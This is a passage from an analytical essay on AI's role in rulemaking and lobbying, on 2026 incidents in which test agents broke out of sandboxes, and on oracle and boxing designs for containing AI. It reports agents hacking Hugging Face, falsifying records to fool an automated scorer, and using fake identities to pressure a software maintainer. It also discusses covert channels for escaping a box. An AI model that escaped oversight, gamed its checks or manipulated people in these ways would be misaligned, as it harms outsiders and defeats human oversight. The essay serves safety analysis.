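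The economist Broughel thinks AI will have more effect on comments that used to be expensive to produce. A detailed technical submission once showed that its sender had expertise and something at stake. Such submissions do change rules. When the US government's audit office surveyed 52 federal programme offices, almost all said comments had led to at least some substantive changes. If anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment for free, agencies may start to discount them all, and real experts may stop writing. An AI's comments would then carry less weight, but the agency would also hear from fewer of the people best able to explain why loosening a rule would be dangerous.

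### Officials who use AI to write and repeal rules

An agency that drafts its rules with AI gives the AI far more influence over the text than an outside commenter has. In December 2025, the US Transportation Department showed more than 100 of its staff how to draft rules with Gemini, Google's AI model. The department's rules help keep aircraft in the air and stop gas pipelines from exploding. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the writing. "We don't need the perfect rule," the department's chief lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues. "We want good enough." He said that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and that a rule could be ready for White House review in 30 days.

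In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would become law. The presenter was not very worried about errors, because staff would correct them. But since President Trump returned to office, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

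The department's leaders wanted this, and they cared most about speed. The danger here is careless deployment inside the regulator. If Gemini left an old protection out of an aviation rule and a tired proofreader missed the omission, the protection could disappear without either the AI or any official trying to remove it.

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body closely associated with Elon Musk, developed an AI tool to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and find those that the law no longer required. The goal was to halve the number of regulations by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration, according to PYMNTS's *DOGE Develops Custom AI Model for Regulatory ‘Delete’ List*. According to a leaked presentation described in Geek News Central's *DOGE has built an AI tool* (2025), the housing department had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083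 sections of regulation, and the federal consumer finance regulator had used it to write all of its deregulations.

People also chose what such tools looked for. Government documents describe SweetREX, a repeal tool built by one of Musk's followers, as targeting rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or used racial classifications, according to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). The goal of deregulation came from the administration, not from AI. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) calls it a central objective of the administration's 2025 regulatory agenda.

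AI could still have affected which rules ended up on the list. Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* quotes a Washington Post report in which a housing department employee said the tool had wrongly concluded in a couple of places that a regulation went beyond the law. An official who trusted the tool might have repealed a rule that should have been kept under DOGE's own criteria.

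The January 2026 deadline has passed, and agencies have since reported narrower uses. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) describes a Treasury tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, and that the Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the Transportation Department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one told ProPublica it was "very much a marketing thing".

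Courts may slow agencies' use of AI in rulemaking. US law requires agencies to give reasons for their rules, and former federal officials warn that judges could overturn decisions if an agency can't explain how its AI reached a conclusion. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports similar concerns about the administration's deregulation. Agencies must also justify repeals, so courts can protect old rules as well as shape new ones, but only if somebody sues.

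Ascher, a lawyer, warns that officials may rubber-stamp AI drafts because the text is fluent and there is too much of it to read. He also points out that language models will make weak but plausible arguments on request, so an official who asks for reasons to repeal a safety rule will probably get some. From outside, this could look as though the AI had pushed for repeal, when it had only done what the official asked.

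### Political money and loyal users

AI developers, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Much of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, compares the donations to earlier spending by the cryptocurrency, oil and drug industries.

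The donors disagreed about how strict AI rules should be. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, while Andreessen and Horowitz's firm backed a rival group that opposes strict state laws on AI. Because the $180 million includes money from both sides, it shows how much the industry cares about regulation but not how hard it pushed for looser rules.

The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in November despite spending heavily, while groups favouring AI safety did well. It also concluded that AI didn't seem to decide many races, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. People supplied the money and chose the candidates, so AI's persuasive ability had little to do with the result.

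In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were attached to GPT-4o's warm, agreeable manner, and some said losing it felt like losing a friend. Users protested on social media and appealed directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to bring it back. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers.

The AI's manner affected the outcome here, since few people would have campaigned for a model they didn't like. But unlike Bostrom's superintelligence, GPT-4o had no known plan to win human supporters. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep its customers happy, and it was restoring a product it had sold for more than a year, not lifting a safety restriction. The users' influence was limited too, since OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

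A company that withdrew a popular model because it was dangerous could face the same pressure. Its users would see the friendly conversations and might never see the evidence of danger.

### Which way the rules are moving

Some important protections are getting weaker or arriving later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for many high-risk uses, including some in critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said companies needed more time because the technical standards weren't ready. The heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause that summer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Act as one thing that slows AI's entry into dangerous work, so their argument is weaker during any delay.

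The United States is loosening its rules for self-driving cars. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June 2026 the Transportation Department proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated vehicles. A pedal is little use in a car designed to have no driver, but it is one of the few ways a passenger could overrule the AI. In September, the department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* announced a strategy to prioritise safety and "cut red tape".

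California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, requires certain developers of advanced AI to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the television station KION. Another law from that year stops people who built or used an AI from defending themselves in a civil case by arguing that it acted autonomously, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*. This gives deployers a reason to be careful. In 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed all but one of the privacy, AI and advertising bills listed in *California Legislation* (2026), a summary of the session by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

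GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) gives the text of a new California law under which AI systems do not count as members of the public entitled to take part in rule-making. The law also bans people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may still use AI to help with an ordinary number of their own comments. If CiviClick's chief executive is right that the company used no AI in the South Coast campaign, the ban would not have covered that campaign's emails, even if some were forged. The law also does not restrict AI that an agency's own staff consult.

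The Trump administration imposed the most forceful new restriction, despite its enthusiasm for deregulation. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. An executive order in June had asked developers for early access to their best models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the result as licensing in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

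Officials imposed and lifted a major restriction within 19 days. Export controls let them act without the months of public comment that an ordinary regulation usually needs. That speed is valuable if a model turns out to be dangerous. But it also means a company or an AI that wanted the restriction lifted would need to persuade only a few officials, and the public might never learn what convinced them. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

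Overall, rules have tightened for developers of the most capable models and have loosened or been delayed for some uses of AI in the physical world. Regulators can still reverse course in particular cases, as California did in November when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

### Whether any AI has lobbied for itself

No publicly known case shows an AI seeking looser laws or regulations for its own ends. In every case above, people wanted the change for their own reasons, such as profit, ideology, speed or affection for a chatbot. In the South Coast case, it isn't even certain that anyone used AI to write the comments.

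This is more reassuring about mass campaigns than about AI summaries of public comments. Journalists and investigators have traced mass campaigns to particular firms and internet addresses, so someone would have had a fair chance of noticing if an AI had organised a large one for its own freedom. An AI that summarises comments for an agency leaves much less for outsiders to find. If it consistently played down objections to looser AI rules, the summaries might look the same whether the cause was an aim of its own, a simple error or eagerness to please an official who wanted the rules gone.

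## How carefully AI is tested and deployed

No AI is publicly known to have lobbied for looser rules, but in July 2026 AI agents in two separate tests targeted companies and people not involved in the tests. In both cases the testers had deliberately switched off some of the models' usual safeguards and were slow to notice what the agents were doing. Driverless taxis, which regulators have watched on public roads for years, have a more reassuring record.

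### The warnings OpenAI missed

While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, its agents broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

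| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent communicating through an unauthorised channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not make the problem clear to the leaders who handled the July response |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents moving through the company's network | Decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
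| 4–5 July | An internal service failing under the agents' activity | Repaired and rebuilt the service, then resumed the tests |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It had contained the attack by the time OpenAI told it who was responsible, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were involved. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

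The June decision looks like the clearest lapse, because staff let the evaluation continue after finding the cause of the alert. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says in its blog post that they should have.

The three missed warnings were connected. The leaders who dealt with the July failure didn't know about the agents' unauthorised channel, so they could repair the service without realising that the agents were the problem. This made missing all three warnings more likely than if they had been independent. If each had an independent 60% chance of making somebody stop the tests, all three would fail only about 6% of the time.

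In OpenAI's defence, it had tested the environment beforehand, and the agents got out through flaws nobody there knew about. It also had a reason to remove the protections it puts on its public products, since it wanted to know what the models could do without them. But removing them made supervision more important. OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on this test.

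OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring using lessons from the same incident. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT.

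The harm to Hugging Face therefore required both a technical breakout and a negligent failure to stop it. This is an AND gate, whereas in the fault tree at the start, either one was enough to let an AI out. Suppose a group of agents has a 3% yearly chance of breaking out. If staff would overlook or tolerate 80% of breakouts until an outsider was harmed, the yearly chance of such harm would be 2.4%. If they would overlook or tolerate only 10%, it would be 0.3%, so better supervision can reduce the danger from breakouts even if the barriers stay the same.

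Persuading people played no part. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to influence its staff, and nobody there lifted a restriction at an agent's request. One agent suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but another rejected the idea. The agents had more influence over each other. One that had doubts about taking unauthorised action went ahead after another told it to, although neither had authority to permit it.

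The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, but apparently not their users. Nolan's *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, reports that the Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh saw no sign that the models had tried to mislead their users. A month later METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, reported that the agents had put a lot of work into altering records of their own actions to convince the test's automated scorer that they had solved its problems honestly.

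OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. It has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff would have had to stop the evaluation after the June alert, because the alert was real.

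Outsiders can't fully check this account of what the staff did. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out all three early warnings. According to Forlini, the company also hasn't published the instructions it gave the agents, so it is hard to know how clearly they were told what was off limits.

### A test with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute did this to measure the most that the models could do, and that such settings were common practice among evaluators.

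The agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The rates are rough at best, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

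In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It needed a human maintainer's approval, so it created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also contacted other people directly and tried to get them to run malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

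Here, an AI that nobody had told to deceive people tried to persuade a real gatekeeper. AISI had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way. But the agent was trying to finish its assigned task. It didn't ask for its own release, and didn't need to, because AISI had already connected it to the internet. The maintainer also had advantages that the gatekeeper in the AI-box game lacks, including the freedom to stop replying. And one refusal is very little evidence of how often such an attempt would succeed.

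AISI contributed to the incident through careless deployment. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The first of the 19 actions took place on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff then stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour.

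A mistake in some of the task instructions made the problem worse by leading the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's limits. But the agent behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. No one had specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, either. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

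Anthropic investigated several incidents involving its models and found two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would take harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task. Testers therefore can't count on a model to detect that an exercise has become real and stop.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding live monitoring and checking that tasks can be solved in the intended way. These precautions are becoming more important. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's previous models.

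AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer was alert, and so was a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. Neither worked for AISI or had agreed to take part in its test.

### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a careful deployer, has much better evidence of safety than most users of AI. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that, by Waymo's own figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives that distance as 271 million miles. These figures imply that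 Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,026.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes instead of 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Comparing the two fairly is harder, because crash data for driverless cars are more difficult to sort through than data for human drivers, as Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*.

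Waymo has had persistent trouble with closed freeway lanes. It began opening freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because of the risk that they would drive in construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It then returned to freeways, starting in Phoenix.

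On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then restricted freeway rides in its other markets.

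Later that month Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other followed a collision and concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had already finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

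Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with school buses. Federal investigators are examining whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Two federal agencies are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school.

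A company can have an excellent average safety record and still fail repeatedly in specific situations. Closed lanes make up a tiny share of the miles Waymo drives, so its mistakes there barely affect its crash rate, but they can still endanger road crews. Problems with both closed lanes and school buses continued after Waymo tried to correct them. So even a company with years of data and a strong reason to be careful can misjudge whether its AI is ready.

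The case still gives Narayanan and Kapoor's view some support. The ban took effect six days after the three cars entered the construction site, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the closed-lane incidents. The regulator acted before a disaster, unlike the regulators in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the Flash Crash.

California took much longer to grant permission than to withdraw it. Waymo needed approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission as well as the Department of Motor Vehicles to expand its service area and introduce a new vehicle. It applied to the commission on 28 January and received approval 198 days later, on 14 August (CPUC, 2026). This is appropriate for a safety-critical system, because a wrong approval can kill people, whereas a wrong refusal loses a company some months of business.

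### Developers, deployers and the cases nobody reports

OpenAI was testing models it had built, so its lapse was a developer's. AISI's lapse was a deployer's, because it was using other companies' models, though only in a test. Waymo both builds and operates its driving system, so at least the people who can fix it learn about faults that occur on the road.

The company that develops a medical AI tool is usually separate from the hospital that deploys it, so each can catch the other's mistakes. Neither caught the problems with Epic's sepsis tool in time. A hospital that had first tried the tool on its own patients, without acting on the results, might have noticed how many sepsis cases the tool missed.

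Deployers can also ignore restrictions that others impose. The US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, yet the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. This suggests that an official warning about a supplier may not keep its AI out of an intelligence agency that finds it useful, though it isn't evidence that the agency tested the model badly.

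Most of the incidents that became public in the summer of 2026 happened during testing. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems in tests before release. OpenAI learned of another incident on 29 July from Irregular, a company that tests its models. This doesn't necessarily mean that developers and testers are more careless than the businesses and agencies that use AI every day.

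The conclusion doesn't follow, because the number of reported lapses depends on what share become public as well as on how many occur. Suppose developers have 6 serious lapses in a year and deployers have 60. If half of the developers' lapses become public but only one in 30 of the deployers' do, newspapers will report 3 by developers and 2 by deployers, and developers will look worse even though deployers had ten times as many.

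Such a difference is plausible. OpenAI could give investigators about 1,300 transcripts of what its agents did and how they reasoned, whereas a small firm that connects an agent to its customer database may keep no useful records. Large developers also attract attention from reporters and prosecutors. Alabama's attorney general, for example, has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

But developers' lapses can stay hidden too. Hugging Face spoke publicly about the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public might never have heard about it. The law may not help much, since Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Ó hÉigeartaigh wants outsiders to be able to see what happens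 inside AI companies before something goes wrong.

The cluster of reports may also partly reflect how hard people were looking. AISI, for example, is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. So the 2026 cases are good evidence that careful organisations make serious mistakes with AI, but poor evidence about whether developers or deployers make more of them.

Successful manipulation is probably harder to detect than carelessness. The maintainer who turned Mythos 5 down had recognised that something was wrong, but one who approved the code might have gone on believing that several helpful strangers had recommended it. Even at AISI, the alarm that exposed the agent was triggered by unusual data transfers, not by anything it had written to a person.

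## Designs that limit what an AI can gain by persuading people

Because successful manipulation is hard to detect, some researchers try to design systems that prevent it. They either limit what an AI can say to people or set up its rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing people. Most of these designs are for AI that answers questions, not for agents that act through software tools.

### Fewer conversations and narrower channels

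The oldest of these designs is the question-answering oracle, which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Even a perfectly boxed oracle affects the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that an oracle might win its release through bribery, blackmail or feigned benevolence. It might also get out without ever mentioning release, by giving answers whose side effects eventually free it.

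One precaution is to limit who talks to the AI. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* points out that few people need to deal with it directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. Ordinary corporate security, by contrast, has to protect thousands of untrained employees. The AI might still reach other people indirectly, for example by hiding a message in an image or varying its computation so that its electricity use forms a pattern. Someone with no training might then do something that seems harmless, such as plugging in a cable.

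A laboratory can also limit what the AI knows about its gatekeepers. It can erase what the AI learned about them after each run, and withhold books on psychology and salesmanship. Withholding this knowledge conflicts with another safety goal, because researchers who want an AI to learn what people value have to give it information that would also help it manipulate people.

A stricter precaution is to limit what the AI can say. If it must choose one of *n* permitted answers, the most information it can send is

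C = log₂ n bits

One yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages:

| What the AI may send | Possible messages | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| One choice from 32 answers | 32 | 5 bits |
| One choice from 1,024 answers | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| 100 yes/no answers | about 10³⁰ | 100 bits |
| 294 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 | 10⁸⁸² | about 2,930 bits |

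A typical message from the AI that beat elite debaters had 294 words. An AI that can send only 10 bits can't build an argument or respond to a gatekeeper's doubts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a low-bandwidth oracle, an AI that can only choose its answers from a short list. Its designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. If they aren't sure of that length, they may have to make the list much smaller than they would like.

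Splitting a question between two oracles can defeat the limit. Suppose the designers trust any 5-bit message, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message. The same problem arises with a single oracle that cares about its total reward over many questions, so its reward must depend on one answer at a time.

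An answer of only a few bits can also lead people to do a lot. "Yes" is a one-bit answer to "Is it safe to connect the AI to the drug pumps?", and a hospital that trusted the AI completely might connect it on that answer alone. Designers therefore have to restrict the questions too. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where naming an outcome can make it likely, such as which share price will rise most if investors will buy whatever the AI picks.

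A drawback of narrow channels is that they remove explanations along with manipulation. Babcock and colleagues point out that they also make the AI harder to study. Developers in a race would probably refuse such limits, since anyone who accepted them would fall behind. Still, 10 bits can be useful, because they are enough for an oracle to pick the most promising of 1,024 research projects. A funder could then pay for that project and a randomly chosen one, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

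### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke also designed a counterfactual oracle, which can give long answers but earns nothing from their effect on readers. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity *F* that a computer can measure later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives an answer *o*.
2. With a small probability, the system erases the answer, so that nobody ever reads it. An automated scorer waits for the real result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
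3. Otherwise, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where *I* is 1 if the system erased the answer and 0 if it didn't. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the highest expected score by giving its honest expectation of *F*. One such rule is −(F − o)², which penalises the oracle by the square of its error.

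The oracle has no information beforehand about whether anyone will read its answer. It can earn a reward only if nobody does, so its best strategy is always to predict what would happen in that case. An answer that persuaded a reader to free it would earn zero, like any other answer that people read.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 invented companies whose profits depend partly on published forecasts. Suppose one of them would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast. If people see one, the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 would raise the profit to 7.8, while a forecast of 10.5 would be exactly right, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

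| Forecast | Profit if people read the forecast | Penalty for an ordinary oracle, scored on that profit | Penalty for a counterfactual oracle, if the forecast is erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 20.25 |

An ordinary oracle does best by forecasting 10.5, which inflates the company's profit, while a counterfactual oracle does best by forecasting 6. When the researchers trained a small neural network this way, its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. The experiment confirms that training with the scoring rule produces the intended kind of forecast. It couldn't test resistance to manipulation, because the network couldn't manipulate anyone.

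The design requires that the oracle have no way to manipulate the automated scorer. It also requires that people not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle's score could then depend on how they act on the second's answer. The scorer also needs a real result to measure. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the system has erased the answer.

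Another drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that this is ideal for warnings, because people who ask about future risks hope to prevent them. For example, an oracle could predict how many people a flood would kill if nobody saw the forecast, and the city could then evacuate. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the AI's planning model, so operators don't have to throw away real answers.

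For other questions, Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a world where nobody reads the answer is the wrong one to consider. A founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed will read the answer, and so will her investors. If the oracle takes their reactions into account, it may find that forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be accurate once announced. Choosing between them would give the oracle power over whether the company succeeds.

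Heitzig would remove this choice by having the oracle use a fixed mathematical rule to report a range. In simple cases, one end of the range is what would happen if the oracle said nothing, and the other is the self-fulfilling forecast that people would reach by asking repeatedly. For the company above, the range would be 6 to 10.5 if readers responded to ranges much as they do to single forecasts. The founder would get an answer that stays correct after she reads it, but a wide range might not help her much.

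Forecasts can be self-fulfilling even when the forecaster has no skill. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI predicted their choices. An AI that always predicted two boxes became more accurate over time because people took two boxes more often. Someone who saw only its record might have concluded that it was good at predicting people's choices.

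### Sealing the operator in with the AI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a different way to make outside influence worthless to the AI. In their design, called boxed myopic AI, a human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room that lets no information out. They exchange text, and the operator rewards each of the AI's messages with a score from 0 to 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI scores zero for every remaining step. The AI is "myopic" because it acts only to maximise its reward in the current episode.

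Suppose an episode has ten steps and the AI expects to score 0.8 on each. It scores 8 if it stays to the end but only 3.2 if it persuades the operator to leave after four steps, and nothing the operator does outside can add to that. An AI with this reward has no use for money, allies or an internet connection, although these would help with almost any longer-term aim.

This argument has a gap, because the AI has to learn how its reward works and might get it wrong. The computer stores each score in its memory. The AI could come to believe that the stored number is its reward, and that somebody could still change it after the episode. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into having the number changed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the AI can't learn from past experience that this belief is wrong.

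Cohen and colleagues try to close the gap by making the AI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. They expect a model that tracks both the room and the outside world to need more memory than one that tracks only the room. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's starting weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, needing ten more cells cuts a model's starting weight to 1/1,024 of what it would otherwise be.

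Their safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which the AI's reward doesn't depend on anything its actions in that episode cause outside the room. As β approaches zero, the probability that the AI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The theorem assumes that:

- the true model of the world is among those the AI considers
- any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one
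- nobody has tampered with the computer.

According to a separate theorem, the AI will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions during training. The result also requires the mentor's way of choosing actions to be among those the AI considers.

The word "eventually" is a serious limitation, because the theorem sets no date by which the AI becomes safe. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, offers only informal, though plausible, arguments about the period before that. It argues that the AI should quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, probably long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

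Nobody could build the system as specified, either, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. A practical version would need approximations, and the theorem doesn't show that a system using them would be safe.

The AI can still gain by deceiving the operator. It earns its reward by giving a convincing answer, which has to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of deception tolerable because the AI has no goals outside the room. If an answer turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can go in next time and ask the AI for the best argument against its own new proposal.

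They take blackmail more seriously. The AI might threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high score. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving. This defence fails if the operator unknowingly carries out harmful instructions.

### Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

Oracles and sealed rooms are meant to contain an AI that may already have aims of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes training an AI that is very unlikely to develop any. This AI estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. The data distinguish facts from claims, so if a blog post says a drug is safe, the AI learns that somebody wrote this, not that the drug is safe.

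The training process never rewards the predictor for what happens after people read its answers, so it doesn't teach the predictor to please or sway them. Chatbots can learn to do this because developers often train them on people's ratings. A separate program withholds any answer whose predicted risk of harm is too high.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that

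P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here *R* is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up of any group with the same training error, before training favours some predictors over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could accidentally multiply that share. To take invented figures, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The researchers argue that *R* and *C* should both be small, but they don't measure them.

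The result covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor. The design is also incomplete, because the researchers specify what labelling facts and claims must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

### Letting out only what a machine can check

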